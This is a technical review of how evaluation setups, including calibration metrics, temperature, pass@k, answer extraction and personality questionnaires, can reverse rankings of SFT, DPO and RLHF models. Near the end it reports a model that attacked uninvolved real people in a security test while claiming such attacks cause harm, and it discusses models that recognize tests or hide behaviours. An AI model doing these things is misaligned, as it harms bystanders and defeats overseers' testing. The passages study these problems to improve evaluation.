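*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. It proposes a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs, and reports an average ECE of 0.112 for SFT and 0.101 for ordinary DPO. In a separate breakdown by confidence level, PPO has a lower error than DPO at every level. The error is therefore highest for SFT, lower for DPO and lowest for PPO. Xie and colleagues found the opposite order, with GRPO in place of PPO.

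The two studies measured different things. Abas and colleagues calculated ECE from the probabilities of a verifier that checks the claims in an answer, along with a judge's confidence signals where these were available. They did not use the trained policy's probabilities for its own answers. A low ECE in this table therefore means the verifier and judge are well calibrated on a model's text. DPO could lower ECE by making a model's answers easier to check, even if the model's own probabilities became more extreme. The difference of 0.011 is also small, so it is weak evidence that DPO makes models better calibrated than SFT.

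### Whether the ranking depends on the reading

Base models rank above tuned ones in calibration whether confidence is measured by token probabilities, P(True), either kind of stated confidence or agreement among samples. The order among tuned models, however, depends on the measure. With the chat template, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE than Qwen3 4B by token probability (0.167 against 0.242) but a higher one by P(True) (0.233 against 0.214). Two models trained by different methods could switch ranks in the same way.

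None of these studies measures the confidence of SFT, RLHF and DPO models by token probability, sample agreement and stated percentage on the same questions. The best evidence for ranking SFT first is still Xie and colleagues' table, which uses token probabilities that SFT trained directly. Wang and colleagues compared two models on three measures and found the same order each time, but all three measures used the model's stated score in some way, so they weren't independent checks.

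### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence $p$ after its answer, with a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the model is right with probability $a$, the average reward is

$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2,$$

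which is highest at $p = a$. The model therefore earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. After training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Wang and colleagues compared an equivalent form of this reward with a reward for correctness alone. They trained Qwen3 8B on math problems and tested its stated confidence on eight math benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions. They also tried SFT on confidence targets. Each target was the average of the model's success rate on that question and a score for the particular answer, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

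| | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4% | 71.9% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| RL, correctness reward only | 31.5% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| RL, with calibration reward | 14.5% | 82.4% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| SFT on confidence targets | 14.2% | 79.9% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| SFT, then RL with calibration reward | 8.6% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 71.3% |

Changing the reward cut the ECE on math by more than half, so a high ECE after ordinary RLHF reflects the reward more than reinforcement learning in general. In the table, SFT matched training with the calibration reward on math, but its AUROC fell below the starting model's on the other benchmarks, where the questions were less like the training data. On those benchmarks SFT had a lower ECE than reinforcement learning but also a lower AUROC, so which method ranks first depends on which measure is reported.

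The order of training matters because a model can only learn from confidence values that it sometimes states. Wang and colleagues prove that the learning signal for each value is proportional to how often the model produces it. Before training, three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of answers, so reinforcement learning could rarely reward low confidence in a wrong answer until SFT had spread the values out.

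### Sampling temperature

Every test that samples answers depends on temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less random. At each step the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature $T = 1$, they have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Raising $T$ makes samples agree less, so confidence measured by their agreement falls even though the weights haven't changed.

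A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same temperature. In the yes-or-no example, the probability of "yes" ended at 0.70 with SFT and 0.992 with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The second model would need a temperature of about 5.7 to output "yes" 70% of the time. At $T = 1$ it behaves much like the SFT model at a very low temperature, so testing at one setting can make a difference in logit scale look like a difference in what the models learned.

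Temperature can also correct calibration. In the ECE example, the model that was always 95% confident would become perfectly calibrated if a tester fitted a temperature of about 3.5 on separate questions and applied it to the model's yes-or-no probabilities. For two-option answers, this rescaling never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. A method whose only fault is a high ECE is therefore easy to fix. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, SFT also led on AUROC, which suggests that rescaling wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

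### Diversity

Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs but produced less diverse outputs. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists low entropy (probability concentrated on few outputs) and a possible loss of calibration among the known traits of RLHF models.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, presented at the student workshop of the EACL conference in March 2026, extends this comparison to DPO, KTO and ORPO. All the models come from LLaMA 7B, an old model by now. Each wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the researchers measured diversity in three ways:

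- the distance between answers' sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning
- how rarely one answer logically implies another, according to a language inference model
- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for how many a text of that length should have

The results below are for prompts like those in training. The columns for individual measures show results at $T = 1.0$, and higher numbers mean more diversity.

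| | Embeddings | Inference | Word sequences | Combined, $T = 1.0$ | Combined, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.135 |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.651 | 0.696 | 0.480 | 0.141 |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.474 | 0.152 |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.610 | 0.701 | 0.459 | 0.162 |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.635 | 0.710 | 0.485 | 0.148 |

The ranking of methods by diversity depends on both the measure and the temperature. DPO's answers are less diverse than SFT's by embeddings but more diverse by word sequences, which could mean that they express fewer distinct ideas in more varied wording. KTO has the highest combined diversity score at $T = 0.1$ and the lowest at $T = 1.0$. Raising the temperature roughly tripled every method's score, while the methods differ by less than 0.03 at either temperature.

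The paper describes the combined score as an average of all three measures, but the numbers match an average of only the embedding and word-sequence measures. PPO's separate scores at $T = 0.1$ also average to 0.161, not the listed 0.141, though KTO comes first with either value.

The paper concludes from the embedding scores that every method except ORPO reduces diversity compared with SFT. At $T = 1.0$, this is true of DPO and KTO on all four sets of prompts, but PPO, the method Kirk and colleagues studied, scored above SFT on two sets and below it on the other two. The researchers set PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, which may have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. They also used safety data for the preference methods but not for SFT, so the differences don't come from the objectives alone.

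More diversity isn't always better. A model that gives 16 different wrong dates for a battle is more diverse than one that gives the right date every time. Diversity scores are most useful for tasks with many good answers, such as suggesting names or story ideas, and a tester should report them together with a measure of quality.

### Pass@k

When a program can check the answers, as with unit tests for code, varied attempts have a clear benefit. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each attempt,

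$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1-p_x)^k\right].$$

Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.3.

| | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Model A is better for someone who will read one answer, and model B is better for someone who can check two or more. Both rankings are correct, so a comparison of training methods has to include the value of $k$, the number of answers sampled per prompt.

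Testers should estimate pass@$k$ from more than $k$ samples. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ samples right on a problem, the standard unbiased estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random set of $k$ of those samples includes a correct one. With 4 correct out of 16 and $k = 8$, this gives 0.96. Putting the observed success rate $p = 0.25$ into $1 - (1-p)^k$ gives 0.90, and this method underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

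A high pass@$k$ is of little use if nobody can tell which answer is right. Without a checker, people often take a majority vote, which helps less. In Wang and colleagues' math tests, the model trained with the calibration reward got 65.3% right with single answers and 70.9% with a vote, usually among four answers. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@$k$. Random guessing gets a pass@16 of 99% on four-option questions, and it solves 23% of problems in 256 attempts when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pass@$k$ at large $k$ is therefore more trustworthy for code with thorough tests than for problems with short answers.

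### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in real models. It compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, across several model families, algorithms and benchmarks in math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, including $k = 1$, but the base models did better at large $k$. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that the training made existing solutions more likely and that the base model limits what such training can achieve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new reasoning patterns.

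The conclusion that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely fits the theory of small updates. Guo, Gu and colleagues approximate one step of reinforcement learning with a formula like the exact RLHF solution in the first section, except that the old policy replaces the reference model and a step size $\eta$ replaces $1/\beta$. Under this formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But the formula doesn't explain why the base models score higher at large $k$. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the update raises the chance of success on every problem the model can sometimes solve, so pass@$k$ should never fall for any $k$. If $e^\eta = 10$, a success rate of 1% becomes 9%. The losses must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, possibly limited sampling. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, the eight answers drawn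 in training will almost never include a correct one to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and can make that rare solution even rarer.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order, often from easy to hard. This could help because practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one. If that rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one correct answer among eight samples goes from 0.08% to 7.7%, so reinforcement learning has a correct answer to reward more often. The 2025 results describe the training runs of that time and can't establish a limit for methods that choose or order their problems differently.

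Pass@$k$ also depends on sampling temperature. Suppose a trained model gives the correct one-word answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 99%. Its pass@8 is 8% at $T = 1$ but just over 50% at $T = 2$. A drop in pass@$k$ at one temperature could therefore mean that the model has lost a solution, or only that it has become more certain of another answer. Plotting pass@$k$ for each model at several temperatures would help distinguish these cases. A trained model that catches up at a higher temperature has not lost the solution.

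This debate concerns rewards from automatic checkers, so it doesn't settle how RLHF with a learned reward compares with DPO. Both can concentrate probability in the same way, and a tester can use the same plots for them. SFT needs more care because its pass@$k$ depends on where the training examples came from. Training on a stronger model's solutions can add answers that the starting model would never have sampled, while training on the model's own best answers mostly makes existing answers more frequent.

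## Benchmark accuracy and answer format

A program can mark questions with one right answer, so no judge or reward model is needed. But models answer in free text, and the program must extract the answer before marking it. If one training method teaches a model to write its answer in a form the program can extract and another doesn't, the models' scores will differ even when they get the same questions right.

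### From question to score

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, each with a number as its answer. Epoch AI's *GSM8K*, a short description of the benchmark, notes that exact matching makes mistakes easy to compare across models. That is true only if the models state their answers in the same way. A test has five steps:

1. The tester puts the question into a prompt template, the text and formatting that surround it.
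2. The tester may add worked examples, which also show the model how to write its answer.
3. The model generates text until it stops or reaches a length limit.
4. An extractor, usually a few lines of code, picks out the final answer.
5. The scorer compares this with the reference answer, and may or may not treat "0.5" and "1/2" as equal.

The prompt template alone can make a capable model score poorly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before any fine-tuning, and changed only the prompt.

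| Prompt | MATH-500 | Average of five math benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template (asks for reasoning and answer inside tags) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-Math template | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Question only | 69.0% | 38.2% |

Generation settings and evaluation tools can also affect scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that short length limits cut off reasoning and lower scores. They also ran two models through two evaluation tools on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition. One model scored 26.6% with both tools, but the second scored 22.2% with one tool and 17.7% with the other.

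There are two common rules for extracting answers on GSM8K, both defined in the training library XTuner. Strict extraction accepts only a number after four hash signs, and flexible extraction takes the last number in the text. The hash signs come from the dataset's own solutions, one of which ends with "#### 16" in *gsm8k promise*, an annotated copy. In Oumi, another training library, a programmer commented beside the strict rule that "this also tests the formatting of the model". The evaluation tool EvalScope expects the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command, so an answer formatted correctly for one tool can be formatted incorrectly for another.

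Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right, and the extractor finds a share $f$ of those right answers. Ignoring lucky misreadings, the score is

$$\text{score} = a f.$$

A model with $a = 0.80$ and $f = 0.75$ scores 60%. If training raises $f$ to 0.95 without changing $a$, the score rises to 76%, although the model solves no new problems. Two models with the same $a$ and different $f$ get different scores, so the test is not invariant if its purpose is to measure $a$.

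### A ranking that reverses with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of training methods on GSM8K. Li ran all the methods in one codebase with the same optimizer settings, starting from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. SFT used the reference solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers to those problems. SGRPO is a version of GRPO that calculates its updates token by token. The scores below use strict extraction.

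| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference model, ranks last in the table at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. (Two other GRPO variants did worse than SimPO at 0.5B, and one of them broke down completely.) SFT is the best offline method at 1.5B and the worst at 7B. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion caused by model scale, and recommends SFT for small models and SimPO for models of 7B and above.

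The drop at 3B is a warning sign, since a 3B model should not be worse at arithmetic than a 1.5B model from the same family. An appendix scores some of the same models with both extraction rules:

| | Strict | Flexible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% | −52.2 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% | −26.2 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | −26.5 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | −33.7 |
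| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% | −3.9 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% | −1.1 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% | −1.7 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% | −2.3 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% | +4.9 |

At 3B, SFT raised the strict score by about 7 points but lowered the flexible score by almost 19, so whether training helped depends on the extraction rule. The difference between the two scores shrank by 26 points, mostly because the flexible score fell, though Li describes the smaller difference as SFT partly fixing the format problem.

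The prompt may explain why the 3B models did so badly on format. Li used no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B and 7B, but doesn't give a number for 3B. If the 3B prompt had no examples, it would not have shown the hash signs. Format also inflates the apparent effect of scale. DPO's score rises by about 67 points from 3B to 7B under strict extraction, but by only 42 under flexible extraction.

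Under flexible extraction, SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B falls from 9.4 points to 0.7 (about nine questions). DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of five. Flexible extraction also makes mistakes, so these results don't establish that SimPO's win was only a matter of format.

Perfectly formatted answers would give a difference of zero, because both rules would find the same number. Li nevertheless reads SimPO's +4.9 as a sign of exceptionally well-formatted answers. If Li's evaluation tool applies the rules as XTuner does, a positive difference means the model often wrote the right number after the hash signs and then wrote another number later, perhaps because it didn't stop. Flexible extraction then marks a right answer wrong, so it undercounts SimPO's correct answers, just as strict extraction undercounts SFT's.

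A rough correction is to take the higher of the two scores for each model, since both rules rarely mark a wrong answer as correct. That gives SimPO 85.8%, DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5% and SFT 80.3%. SimPO then leads SFT by 5.5 points and DPO by 0.8, which is too little to separate SimPO from DPO on 1,319 questions. SFT comes last at 7B under all three ways of scoring, so that part of the reversal looks sound, but the claim that SimPO is the best method at 7B does not.

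At 1.5B, SimPO trails SFT by 11 to 13 points under both extraction rules. The two rules give scores within 1.4 points of each other for every method at this size, so extraction doesn't explain SimPO's poor result either.

### Other benchmarks, and the study's limits

The methods differed little on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5B, five methods ranged from 38.7% to 58.0% on GSM8K but only from 26.5% to 27.0% on MATH, a larger set of competition problems, where SimPO ranked second and SGRPO fourth. On three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, the trained models' averages were within 0.5 points of one another at 1.5B and 0.7 points at 7B, and no method scored much above or below the starting model.

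Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training, and suggests that the GSM8K differences come from structured output rather than reasoning. The first conclusion fits the data, but the second doesn't at 1.5B, where the differences are nearly the same under flexible extraction, which ignores the hash signs. The general benchmarks also can't show a gain in format, because they are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, without extracting an answer from the output.

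In a separate experiment, Li trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after a correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li takes this as evidence that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains, but the experiment could easily have missed useful ones. ORPO scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, yet even this four-point difference was not significant after the correction ($p = 0.013$ against a threshold of 0.0026). Li also used each variant's published default settings instead of tuning them.

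The study has one author and covers one model family, and its 7B results are the least secure. A bug kept the random seed from reaching the code that orders the training data, so the repeated 7B runs were identical and each method effectively had one run. After Li fixed the bug, two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, but trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. At 3B, Li found little difference between LoRA and full training, but only on the strict scores, which depend mostly on answer format at that size. Li did not run SGRPO at 3B or 7B, so the reversal is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

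### Scoring the first token

On multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, a tester can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the answer instead of extracting the answer from generated text. This suits a base model whose prompt ends in "Answer:", but a fine-tuned model may begin with "Sure" instead. If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97, "C" 0.02 and "A" 0.01, the tester records C, although the model may go on to write that the answer is A.

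*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often the answer option with the highest first-token probability differs from the one in the model's written answer on MMLU. It used a trained classifier to find the choice in the written answer.

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
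| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

First-token scoring lowers accuracy for every model, but for some far more than others. Mistral v0.1 leads Llama 2 13B by 4.4 points when written answers are scored and by 11.0 points when first tokens are scored. Wang and colleagues found the largest mismatches between the two in models with heavy conversational or safety tuning. Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF, but comparing two model families isn't enough to tell whether RLHF caused the mismatch.

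Refusals can also make a model's first-token answer differ from its written one. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B, partly because it often declined to answer. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero on written answers but still got some credit under first-token scoring. The right score depends on whether the tester wants to measure what the model can work out or what a user would get.

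Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it, and including an example could make it worse. When the prompt contained a sample ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are also more robust to rewording of the question, except in a model whose first tokens and written answers already agreed.

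These models are old, and recent reports on reasoning models mostly use written answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) surveyed 18 releases and found 17 multiple-choice results on subjects outside the training domain. Thirteen were scored from generated text and one from probabilities, while three had no explanation of the scoring method. The problem of extracting answers from text therefore applies to most of these results.

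### Gains that come from a badly measured baseline

A gain is the trained model's score minus the starting model's, so a test that undercounts the starting model exaggerates the gain. Lyu measured how much of this comes from extraction, using released models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning on math. Lyu scored each pair of starting and trained models with extractors copied from public code, then scored the same outputs with one extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in ordinary text. The format share is

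$$\frac{\text{gain with the public extractor} - \text{gain with the common extractor}}{\text{gain with the public extractor}}.$$

With an extractor that looked only inside `\boxed{}`, one model gained 30.6 points on 500 science questions. With the common extractor, it gained 9.8, so 68% of the original gain was due to answer format. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7B models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the common extractor, which puts the format share at 82%. The starting models had mostly written "The correct answer is B", and training had taught them to put the answer in a box. When three language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extractor, the estimated format share was 77%.

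The 82% format share does not apply to reinforcement learning in general. The share was only 2% for a 32B model with a different training recipe, because its starting model already boxed its answers when the prompt asked for it. On GSM8K and MATH-500, where both models in a pair boxed nearly all their answers, there was almost no format gain for extractors that look only in the box. The 82% can't be subtracted from published results because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts.

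Prompts and generation settings can lower a starting model's score and so exaggerate the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized ones. In most of the papers the starting scores were too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. One of the papers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the model before this training, and Liu and colleagues got 69.0% by leaving out the prompt template, which is nearly the score reported after training.

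A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, so this doesn't prove that the training did nothing. Checking would require testing both models in the same improved setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues did so for many released models, choosing suitable settings for each. Most models made by applying reinforcement learning to a small distilled reasoning model showed no significant gain over it. Reinforcement learning did produce real gains when it started from Qwen's base models, raising one 7B model from 64.3% to 76.9% on MATH-500. Models given SFT on reasoning examples improved more consistently, but many of those examples came from stronger models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT loss.

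*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) seems to show that the choice of scorer hardly matters when accuracy is measured by pass@32. Five scorers, from exact matching to AI judges, marked the same saved answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO. All five showed gains of 28 to 33 points on math, and their results differed by at most 1.1 points for any one trained model. Most format errors don't affect pass@32, because one readable right answer in 32 is enough.

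But the starting score looks too low. The untrained model solved only 61% to 65% of the GSM8K and MATH-500 questions, even with 32 attempts at each. With a single attempt, the same model scored 75.8% on GSM8K in Li's study and 77.1% on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' study. Extra attempts can't lower a score in the same setup, so the prompt or the generation settings probably reduced the starting model's score. This would have affected all five scorers, since they marked the same text. Their agreement is evidence that extraction and matching worked, but it can't show whether the prompt and generation settings were sound.

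Fetanat found that the study's program for marking code never ran the tests for one benchmark, so wrong programs passed. Fetanat withdrew those results. The two remaining AI judges scored the untrained model above 95%, which left less than five points for any gain.

Baselines can also be weak because of faulty training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced low SFT scores in several papers to two software bugs. Fixing both raised one 7B model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. With correct SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the model beat the newer methods that had been reported to improve on that sequence. Changing the answer extractor would not have revealed the bugs, because the SFT models really were worse.

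### When format should count

A correct answer in the wrong format should count as wrong if another program has to read the output and can't find the answer, or if the test is meant to measure whether a model follows instructions. In both cases, a training method that teaches the format is valuable, but the prompt should still state the required format or show it in an example. Otherwise the strict score partly measures whether a model's training included that benchmark's conventions.

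Answer format shouldn't affect the score when the evaluation is meant to measure whether training improved mathematical ability, or when people will read the answers. It is also a poor basis for ranking training methods, because some methods train on it directly. SFT on GSM8K's reference solutions raises the probability of the "####" that precedes the final answer in every example, and reinforcement learning does the same if its reward uses strict extraction. DPO learns the format only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in it. A score that uses strict extraction can therefore be another case of objective-probe mismatch.

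A model can learn the answer format and improve at mathematics at different times in the same run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a 1.5B model during GRPO with a strict grader, which required the answer inside tags, and a lenient one, which ignored format. Early in training, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and the use of tags from 9% to 53%, while the lenient score changed much less. After 2,000 more steps, the lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the strict score was also 40.8%. If the comparison had ended early, GRPO's benefit would have appeared to be mostly better use of tags, and the strict score alone would not have shown when the mathematics improved.

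Format problems are also easy to fix. Models often learn the format from worked examples in the prompt, without training, and even a starting phrase can help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a short opening such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3. A stronger remedy is to adapt every model, including the starting model, to the benchmark's format before testing. According to Lyu, when Wang and Heckel did this with a short round of reinforcement learning on the test task, most of the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models disappeared. However, this adaptation changes the weights, so the test then measures what a model can quickly learn to do rather than what it does now.

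The easiest check when comparing SFT, DPO and RLHF is to save every output and score it twice, once with the benchmark's own rule and once with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the starting model's output, which a tester can measure before training anything. If the methods rank in the same order under both rules, the ranking didn't depend on answer format. If the order changes, as it did for SimPO and DPO at 7B, someone needs to read the answers that the two rules score differently.

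## Behavioural tests and auditing tools

A trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has no answer key, so testers estimate it from a model's answers to a questionnaire or its actions in an invented scenario. An audit is more open-ended, because the auditor questions and inspects a model to find a problem that nobody has described in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests and adversarial audits as separate methods, alongside monitoring during training and use.

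Fine-tuning can change both the trait being measured and how the model responds to the test. A model may learn to agree with statements in general, to recognize tests, or to avoid mentioning a behavior it still has. If these effects are stronger under one training method than another, two models with the same score can have different amounts of the trait.

### Personality questionnaires

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave two standard personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all old models by now. The first has 50 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements are reversed, so an extravert should agree with "I am extraverted" and disagree with "I am introverted". To put both kinds on one scale, the researchers replaced each answer $s$ to a reversed statement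 with $6 - s$. They then calculated

$$\text{agree bias} = \text{average score on ordinary statements} - \text{average score on reversed statements}.$$

A consistent person scores about the same on ordinary and reversed statements, which gives a bias near zero. A program that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on ordinary statements and 1 on reversed ones, so its bias is 4. The average bias in a sample of about a million people was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, which was higher than that of 89% of the people but not statistically significant. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had biases of up to 1.5, which were significant ($p < 0.005$).

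This bias can make two models with the same level of a trait score differently. Suppose one has an agree bias of 0.6, the other has 1.5, and the bias affects both kinds of statement equally. If 8 of the 10 statements about extraversion are ordinary and 2 are reversed, the first model's score is too high by 0.18 points and the second's by 0.45. With five of each kind, the errors cancel. Balanced wording matters even more in a test of sycophancy, because a model that agrees with everything looks sycophantic if "agree" is always the sycophantic answer.

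The second questionnaire, the BFI 2, has 60 statements about five personality traits. In human data, the statements form five groups, one per trait, and scores within each group rise and fall together. To get varied answers from a single model, Sühr and colleagues gave it short personas, such as someone who loves to hike, and collected 100 completed questionnaires per setup. No model reproduced the human grouping in any setup. Only GPT-4 showed a tendency to answer ordinary and reversed statements in opposite directions, and that tendency was limited. They conclude that the BFI 2 is not measurement invariant between people and language models.

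They compared models with people, not SFT models with RLHF models, so a questionnaire could fail their test and still work equally well for every training method. But researchers who borrow a human questionnaire usually rely on psychologists' validation of it, which doesn't carry over to models. The closest evidence on training stages is the before-and-after study of instruction tuning in the first section, where questionnaire scores didn't reliably track a separate measure of the same values.

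A tester could use the persona technique to collect 100 questionnaires from an SFT model and 100 from a DPO model trained from the same start, then see whether the statements group in the same way. This would need only one model per method, but it would compare how the two models imitate other people. The check makes sense only if a language model is better treated as a population of personas than as one individual, and Sühr and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this.

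### Why a question and a conversation can rank models differently

A model's answer to even a well-worded question may not predict what it does in conversation. Suppose a user makes a false claim and two models reply as follows.

| | SFT model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the claim | 20% | 30% |
| Corrects the claim | 10% | 60% |
| Does neither | 70% | 10% |
| Chooses "agree" when the only options are "agree" and "correct" | 67% | 33% |

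The last row assumes that the two-option question leaves the odds between agreeing and correcting unchanged. In conversation, the RLHF model agrees with 30% of false claims and the SFT model with 20%. On the two-option question, the SFT model looks twice as sycophantic as the RLHF model because it can't avoid the issue, as it mostly does in conversation.

A forced-choice question measures the ratio of the probabilities of two answers, much like ranking accuracy on fixed pairs, while a conversation measures how often a behavior occurs. Fine-tuning can change the share of replies that give neither answer without changing the ratio, or change the ratio without changing that share. RLHF may raise the share if the reward model scores cautious replies higher, or lower it if raters prefer direct ones. Measuring how often users will receive false agreement therefore requires the conversation. The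 forced choice is more useful for finding out which answer a model is more likely to give when it has to choose.

In practice, the odds can also change. Preference training mostly uses ordinary requests, so its effects may not appear on multiple-choice questions, which look like an exam. Scoring the first token can also give a different result from the model's written answer, as the previous section described. Testing in free conversation avoids both problems but needs a judge, which can have its own biases.

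A model's answers about an action can also contradict what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated versions of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. These models would have scored better on a questionnaire about harming people than their actions deserved.

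### When a model recognizes the test

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two properties. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Evaluation invariance is how far its behavior stays the same whether or not it believes this. A model can be highly aware and still behave the same way.

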